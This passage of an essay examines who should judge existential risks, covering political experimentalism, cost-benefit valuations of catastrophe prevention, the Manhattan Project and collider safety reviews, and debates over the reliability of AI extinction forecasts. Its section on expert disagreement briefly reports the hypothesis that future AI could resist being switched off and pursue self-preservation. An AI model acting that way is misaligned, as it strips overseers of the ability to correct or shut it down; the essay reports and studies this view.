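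*Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by the philosophers Porter and Gibbons, uses these weaknesses to question whether justice requires democracy. It starts from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office.

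Porter and Gibbons reply that people choosing a political system without knowing which generation they would belong to would care a great deal about existential risk, since no generation would want its predecessors to have gambled with its existence. These people would also know that most voters are poorly informed, that voters have little incentive to reason carefully about politics, and that democracies tend to neglect the long term. Democracy therefore probably does not always minimise existential risk. Nobody knows which system would, so these people have a reason not to rule out the alternatives in advance.

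Porter and Gibbons's "political experimentalism" permits societies to try systems without equal votes, provided that they keep Rawls's other requirements, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and that any political inequality benefits everyone. This rules out dictatorship but allows epistocracy, which gives more power to the better informed, and lottocracy, which chooses lawmakers by lottery. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that another system would do better than democracy, or that existential risk outweighs every other reason for democracy.

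Porter and Gibbons compare the choice between democracy and its alternatives to betting on horses. If you see a badly injured horse, you have reason to doubt that it will win every race, even if you haven't seen the others. The comparison is a little unfair to democracy, because scholars have spent decades studying its flaws and have hardly been able to study those of a liberal epistocracy, which has never existed. Porter and Gibbons accept that today's democracies may outperform today's autocracies, but argue that liberal institutions, rather than elections, might explain the difference.

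The argument also favours experts less than it first appears to. Political experimentalism would permit a trial of lottocracy, which is close to a citizens' assembly with the power to make laws, as readily as a trial of rule by specialists. Porter and Gibbons suspect that randomly selected chambers would be among the best reforms for reducing voter ignorance, since the members would hear from experts and have time to deliberate, although chambers that screened out the worst-informed citizens might do better still.

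A bigger difficulty is that experiments with political power can be hard to reverse. People who lose an equal vote may lack the votes to win it back. Porter and Gibbons count permanent, worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe, so an experiment that went badly could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. This is a reason to start with a city or a single agency, under a rule that ends the experiment unless voters renew it.

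### A middle course: citizens' prices and officials' sums

Officials could instead run the calculation but use the value that citizens place on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, propose this partly because they think voters would reject the alternative many longtermists prefer, which is to count future generations as heavily as Bostrom's calculation does. On that view, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that acted on this view might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it from office.

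Standard cost-benefit analysis does not require this. It puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on the trade-offs people accept between money and risk. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year for an extra $700 a year, they in effect value one expected death at $7 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

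Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war over the next century. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% a decade. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

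They then consider a package that includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation below uses deliberately cautious assumptions.

| Step | Result |
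|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (at least 5/9 of that) | about 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | under $400 billion |

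About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if it gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the cut in risk, which is the authors' own judgement. They claim that, across a huge set of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. If the true cut were a tenth of what they suppose, the package's costs would exceed its benefits on the cautious assumptions, but not on their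 preferred ones. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on estimating the chance of an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

Experts can also respect citizens' values without adopting their mistakes by using citizens' own valuations of risk, although those valuations can contain mistakes too. Sunstein cites a survey about serious road injuries in which people would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large. Someone who offered $100 to cut the risk by 4 in 100,000 would then offer $120 to cut it by 12 in 100,000. The first answer values an avoided injury at $2.5 million and the second at $1 million. American agencies mostly avoid this problem by studying wages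 instead, but Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that choices in the labour market show how people value safety elsewhere. Wages are much weaker evidence of how people value preventing the end of civilisation than of how they value avoiding accidents at work.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should campaign openly for public funding of projects that would do little for most people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If longtermists could persuade Americans to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Otherwise, Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should accept the limits that citizens' preferences set. They expect this to sacrifice little safety, because the cheapest measures provide most of the risk reduction and each measure leaves less risk for the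 next to remove.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

Experts have occasionally kept a decision about humanity's survival to themselves. In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met at Berkeley, and Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this released energy faster than the heated air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe checked the idea and soon concluded that it was extremely unlikely. The project continued, and the first test took place in July 1945.

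In a report dated August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They found that the air would always lose energy faster than the reactions supplied it. But they also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

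The best-known number in the story is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been any such probability and insisted that ignition was impossible. Compton's memoir suggests a much smaller risk appetite, since he wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending humanity.

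If Buck was right, Compton set a risk threshold for the whole world without consulting the public. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a three-in-a-million chance meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. That risk might have seemed acceptable to someone afraid of a Nazi bomb, but Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test. If Bethe was right, there was no risk to weigh, and a vote would have achieved nothing except a serious breach of secrecy. This example supports leaving the decision with experts only to the extent that they had ruled out the danger.

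### The collider reviews and Kent's critique

The next example involved no war and no need for secrecy. In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might destroy the Earth. One worry was that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review the danger. Busza led one of the experiments at the collider.

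The four gave theoretical reasons to think a dangerous strangelet impossible or nearly so. They also pointed out that high-energy cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which puts an upper limit on the chance that such collisions cause a disaster. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the chance of catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. They considered this reassuring, and the collider started up in 2000.

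The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With 6 billion people alive, a probability of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review means 60,000. These are upper limits, so the real figures could be far lower or zero. Kent pointed out that nobody would approve an ordinary physics experiment on the assurance that it would kill no more than 120 people on average, though he didn't claim that the collider was dangerous.

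Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with existing radiation policy. Even with a high tolerance for risk and no value given to future generations, he arrived at about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, millions of times stricter than the limit that had reassured his colleagues. Valuing future people, or being more averse to risk, would make it stricter still. Kent and the physicists he criticised could accept the same astronomical evidence and still disagree about whether the earlier limit was low enough, because that was a value judgement.

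CERN, the European physics laboratory, reviewed the safety of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and again in 2008. Five physicists, four of them from CERN, wrote the second review. They argued that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand of the collider's full research programmes. Microscopic black holes made by cosmic rays would usually fly straight through the planet, while those made in the collider might be slow enough to stay, so for black holes the physicists relied on the survival of very dense stars, which would have stopped the fast ones too. An outside committee of scientists endorsed the review, and the collider started up in September 2008.

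The later review made a stronger scientific case and concluded that there was no danger at all. If that was right, CERN was taking no risk that needed anyone's permission. But physicists had again judged by themselves how much assurance was enough. Both laboratories had years to prepare and nothing to hide, so a legislature could have set a risk threshold in advance and left the physicists to show that their machines would meet it.

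## The case against basing policy on these probabilities

A risk threshold is useful only if somebody can tell whether an activity meets it. The collider physicists could at least cite billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has comparable evidence for estimating the risk that AI will cause human extinction, so governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. If they are right, the choice between experts and citizens wrongly assumes that the estimates are good enough to guide either.

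### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is close to the view of Habermas and Rawls that a government must justify coercion with reasons citizens could accept. A government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation, unlike someone who publishes odds for a horse race, since nobody has to take the bet. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. The people and companies who benefit from open models would bear most of the burden, and they could fairly ask where the probability used to justify it came from.

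Forecasters might base a probability on past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of a car accident from a reference class, a set of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might shift the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction through AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

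A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. For asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, which no physical theory covers. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't help estimate whether people could control it.

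That leaves personal judgement, which a government might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why records don't help much here. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overestimates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If they were graded by the Brier score, a common rule that squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better.

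The figure of a trillion questions is so large partly because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, which gives luck a large effect on the comparison. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. But nobody answers that many either, so the problem remains. A forecaster can have an excellent record on elections and still be wildly wrong about very rare events.

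The critics also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The critics don't discuss why the estimates might be too low, because they think that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case.

Narayanan and Kapoor would let governments use forecasts of AI's economic effects or of its scores on meaningful tests, since events will soon show who was right. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. That claim is itself a probability judgement about an unprecedented event, with no better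 reference class than the estimates they reject. They could appeal instead to a presumption of liberty, under which the state should leave people alone when nobody can justify a restriction. That is a respectable position, but their argument would then rest mainly on the presumption, and someone who starts from a presumption of safety could accept everything they say about forecasting and reach the opposite conclusion.

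### Are vague words any better?

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who give up numbers still forecast, only less clearly. "Negligible" is also an estimate, and different readers take such words to mean very different things. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she had a stake in the question.

She imagines two people, a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would move only from 10% to 10.2%.

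The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it give a combined risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the total she started with. To be consistent with that total, her estimate after an attack could be one in 10,000 at most. This mistake rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if she had said "very unlikely" and "a bit more worrying" instead.

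Hickman also values numbers for showing how opinion changes. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while two well-known outlets ran articles predicting that there would probably be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast illustrates well how a number can sum up confusing news, but one success is little evidence of accuracy, and wars between neighbours are much more common than extinctions.

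Hickman disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than their titles suggest. Hickman thinks the exact spread of extinction forecasts matters less to policymakers than the warning signs forecasters identify while making them and the policymaker's own risk appetite. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that. The main disagreement is over whether a government may restrict anything on the basis of an informed guess.

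### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss a danger. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100.

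Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He doesn't say whether this limit should apply to a year, a century or each new AI system, so it illustrates how low the risk should be but isn't usable as a threshold.

Price considers the objection that the probabilities are too weak to guide policy. He replies that risk managers nearly always work with rough and contested estimates, and that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is just one of the options. He also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of disaster. He says this doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people claim for it are far from tiny. But that answer relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. If the true figure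 might be one in a billion, the objection would apply to AI too.

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, asks whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible, or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody knows the size of the risk well enough to justify coercion, which seems to be a third view.

This suggests a way to accept much of both arguments. Price is mainly concerned with when to take a danger seriously, which could mean paying for research, monitoring and emergency plans. These cost money but restrict hardly anyone, so the bar for them can be low. A ban needs a stronger justification. The hard cases are those where the evidence for a ban would arrive too late, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that extinction may be one of them. If a ban could itself increase the risk of catastrophe, as they believe, then the bar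 for taking that danger seriously should be low too.

### The 2022 tournament

Evidence can partly settle how weak these probabilities are. The largest test so far began in 2022 with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

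According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

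RAND's Delphi panels had mostly converged from round to round. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, however, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially moved the other, although participants had months to talk and could earn money by persuading others. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody can check the answer for decades.

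The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public by the institute, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. One of the institute's employees thought such changes would affect experts and superforecasters much less, which is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it. The survey is a reason for caution about asking an assembly of ordinary citizens to produce its own estimates, or even to interpret other people's.

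By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The most striking misses reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* are about AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who did trust the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', which now looks like bad advice on AI progress. But the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same, and both were too optimistic about green technology.

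Short-term records have so far not shown whose view of AI to trust on the long-run risks, although Hickman had hoped they would. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of existential risk. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, even though Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining forecasts would achieve much when forecasters share the same biases. Combining forecasts may still fail for extinction, where shared biases are harder to detect.

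### The panel of May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, which it defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

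| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median estimates of the risk by 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and those for 2030 are more than twelve times as high. So a large part of the uncertainty is about how fast AI will advance, and forecasters can check their predictions of that within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind. Estimates of how likely rapid progress is to lead to catastrophe are still guesswork. The figures also don't show that slowing AI down would divide the risk by five, because a world in which progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one in which governments hold it back.

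To combine the two rows into a single figure, one needs to know how likely each scenario is. For its 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The report presented the result, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If a civil servant had used the 23% to combine the rows, the result would have been meaningless, despite its precision and respectable source.

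A single figure would also hide both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

Another 2026 survey shows how much the definition of catastrophe can change the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method with 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those estimates are far higher than the institute's 0.08% or 1% by 2030, but a catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026)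 reported. COVID-19 cost the United States alone about 160 times that $100 billion. An assembly that heard only "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" wouldn't know which kind of event to imagine.

### Why AI experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI, most of them academics. They rated how far they agreed with statements and how well they knew certain ideas, but gave no probabilities. Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool, and so tend to think that people can simply turn off a system that behaves badly and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

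Many respondents barely knew the arguments for worrying. For example, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the safety literature were generally more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which concerns how humans could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

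Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But worried people are more likely to read about safety, and the correlations were mostly weak. Field's own experiment also counts somewhat against the explanation, because respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies. The sample is also a problem, since only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

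The survey is more useful as a guide to choosing experts. An organiser who invites only safety researchers, or only engineers, is probably also selecting for a particular worldview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and Hickman reports that much of their disagreement also stemmed from fundamental differences in worldview. In biology, *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* found that reviewers of potentially dangerous research also disagree substantially about its risks and how to manage them, so different institutions probably apply different standards to the same danger.

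### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some estimates look much firmer than a survey of opinions because they come from a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that even a careful calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

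P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you put the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. If the argument is flawed, you put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand too. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

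Serious flaws in scientific work aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The cosmic-ray argument for the Brookhaven collider's safety also had a gap, because even if such disasters were common, anyone making the argument would have to live on a planet that had escaped them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion a year, which supported the argument's conclusion despite the flaw.

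Justifying a very small probability requires an implausible degree of confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure the underlying physics is correct, even though it may well imply such a number.

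The method's weakness is that its two extra numbers are guesses. If you thought the risk given a flaw was one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would fall to about two in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that no model can be used to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong. Still, experts can reduce the chance of error by using independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, both will be flawed only one time in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and a separate team look for flaws in the assessment.

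This correction matters most for very low figures, so it does not inflate the usual estimates for AI, and it can lower a high estimate. If an argument gives a 10% risk but has a 50% chance of being flawed, and you would put the risk at 1% without it, your overall estimate should be 5.5%.

### What to give the people who decide

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that an estimate of extinction risk can't justify a costly restriction by itself, but that isn't a reason to keep such estimates from the people who decide. They will form a view of the risk anyway, and without numbers they will find it harder to notice when they disagree or contradict themselves. Even Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough.

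One number is enough when every credible estimate leads to the same decision. If a legislature will accept at most a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the 2026 panel's medians of 2% and 10% are both too high, so combining them loses little. If the limit is 3%, only the slow scenario's 2% passes, and a single figure would hide the fact that the decision depends on the scenario, as it could with the range for accidental nuclear war. The legislature should then see both medians and the spread of individual answers, because the medians don't show that some experts are far more or far less worried. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the distribution around a central estimate of AI risk matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for the separate problem of choosing when the probability is only a range.

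A range without reasons isn't much better than a single number, since everyone can pick the end they prefer. A deliberative body, or a minister, should also get the exact definition of the catastrophe, the main arguments for the high and low figures, and a statement from the dissenters in their own words. If the risk was calculated, they should learn how many independent arguments support the figure and who has tried to find mistakes in it. Experts should say in advance what would change their minds. If a sceptic names a particular kind of cyberattack and it then happens, the legislature will know to ask the experts again.

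## Whether a probability estimate can be free of value judgements

A legislature can apply its own risk appetite to an expert estimate only if the experts haven't already applied theirs. The Red Book's distinction between assessing and managing risk relies on this, as does Cremer and Kemp's plan to separate the science of catastrophe from the ethics. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can keep their values out of a probability estimate.

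### Accepting a hypothesis

Values obviously affect science in some ways. Virologists study pandemics partly because pandemics kill people. But that choice comes before the research, and a virologist who has made it might still weigh the evidence without thinking about what she cares about. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found arguments from examples of this kind too weak, and looked for a value judgement inside the research itself. The argument has three premises:

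- Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
- Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.

If all three are true, scientists have to make value judgements to do their job. For example, we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, but could be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The scientist is weighing what philosophers call inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis and the harm that follows from the error.

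Conventions can hide the value judgement. Many researchers report an effect only if results at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no effect. The 5% threshold is a habit, and Rudner quotes an admission in a statistics textbook that no strict theory supports it. Researchers who follow it have still settled how often they will tolerate false positives, whether or not anyone thought about who would suffer from them.

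Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question. Six years later, Pearl Buck published an answer of three in a million, though it is doubtful.

### Leaving acceptance to the people who act

In the best-known reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let whoever has to act decide whether it is probable enough.

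Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable that the batch contains no active virus, but the hypothesis that it is clean doesn't specify whether it will be given to children or to pet monkeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the batch is 99.9% likely to be clean. If infecting a child is 10,000 times as bad as failing to protect one, a doctor should use the batch only if that probability is above about 99.99%. If the ratio for a monkey is 100, a vet needs only about 99%. A scientist who announces that the batch is clean misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it deprives the vet of a useful vaccine. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist instead gives both of them the 99.9% figure, each can make the right decision.

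This is roughly the arrangement in which experts estimate a catastrophic risk and a deliberative body decides whether to take it. It also prevents people from being cautious twice, an advantage Jeffrey doesn't mention. Suppose an expert believes a risk is 1% but reports 2% to be safe. The legislature, also wanting to be safe, has set its risk threshold at 1.5%. It then forbids something that its own cautious standard would have allowed, and nobody in the legislature can tell that this has happened.

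Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that even with one it would be hard to carry out. He also acknowledged that it doesn't look much like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities. The difference from ordinary science hardly matters for catastrophic risk, where experts already publish probabilities. But the need for a theory matters a great deal, because evidence about unprecedented events leaves so much room for choosing a number.

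### Is stating a probability also an acceptance?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, for the same reasons. But this seems to start a regress, in which we need a further probability to express how sure we are of each one.

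Henschen argued in 2021 that the regress isn't a practical problem, because scientists stop after a step or two. Brown replies in *For Values in Science* that stopping doesn't remove the remaining uncertainty. Scientists who stop have in effect judged that this uncertainty is too small to matter, and whether it matters depends partly on what would happen if they were wrong.

How strong this argument is depends on what kind of probability we mean. If it is a degree of belief, a forecaster who reports 5% is describing her own state of mind, and she doesn't need to accept any further hypothesis to do so. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, reports that the philosopher Eric Winsberg defends Jeffrey in much the same way. But a government wants a degree of belief that comes from careful work, and the forecaster has to stop working at some point. Another month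 studying old accident records might change her estimate, and whether that month is worthwhile depends on what is at stake.

Deciding how much work to put into an estimate involves a value judgement, but a fairly harmless one, because it doesn't push the estimate up or down. It becomes harmful if the analyst keeps checking only when she dislikes the result.

Heather Douglas, whose work revived the debate around 2000, starts from responsibility instead. As Brown reconstructs her argument, scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, including responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes. They therefore ought to consider those consequences, and they can't do so without values. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count as evidence. For example, an expert may double-check a low estimate because a mistake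 would be disastrous, but she may not raise it because she would like the research banned.

Brown describes a near consensus among specialists that science can't and shouldn't be free of values, but some disagree. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that critics of the ideal have mostly rediscovered that scientists can be wrong. They argue that this alone doesn't show that social values are a good guide to when evidence is sufficient, and that using such values could make scientific disputes harder to resolve because people may never agree about them. They also distinguish between having enough evidence for a scientific claim and having enough to act. Their argument is persuasive for research that can wait for more data, but less so for advice to a government that has to decide this year, and most estimates of catastrophic risk are meant as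 advice.

### Fitting a belief into a category

Even an expert whose belief is value-free has to communicate it. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that advisers can't avoid value judgements at this step, because they have to report their beliefs in whatever form policymakers use, and that form is often coarser than the belief. An adviser whose confidence lies between "medium" and "high", but who must report one or the other, has to think about what the government would do in each case. Steele concludes, in a passage that Blessenohl and Sarikaya quote in *Science advice* (2022), that such advisers "commit to an evaluation of the desirability of outcomes".

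On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. An adviser might think the chance that the sea will overwhelm a town's defences this century is between 60% and 72%. The government will probably build a wall if she says "likely" and wait if she says "about as likely as not". Her evidence doesn't favour either phrase, so she will be inclined to say "likely" if she worries more about a flood than about wasting money on a wall, and "about as likely as not" if she worries more about the waste.

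She could instead say "more likely than not", which the IPCC's fuller scale, reproduced in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, uses for anything above 50%. That phrase is correct across her whole range, but it is less informative, since it would be just as correct if she were 95% sure. She could also ignore the scale and say "60% to 72%".

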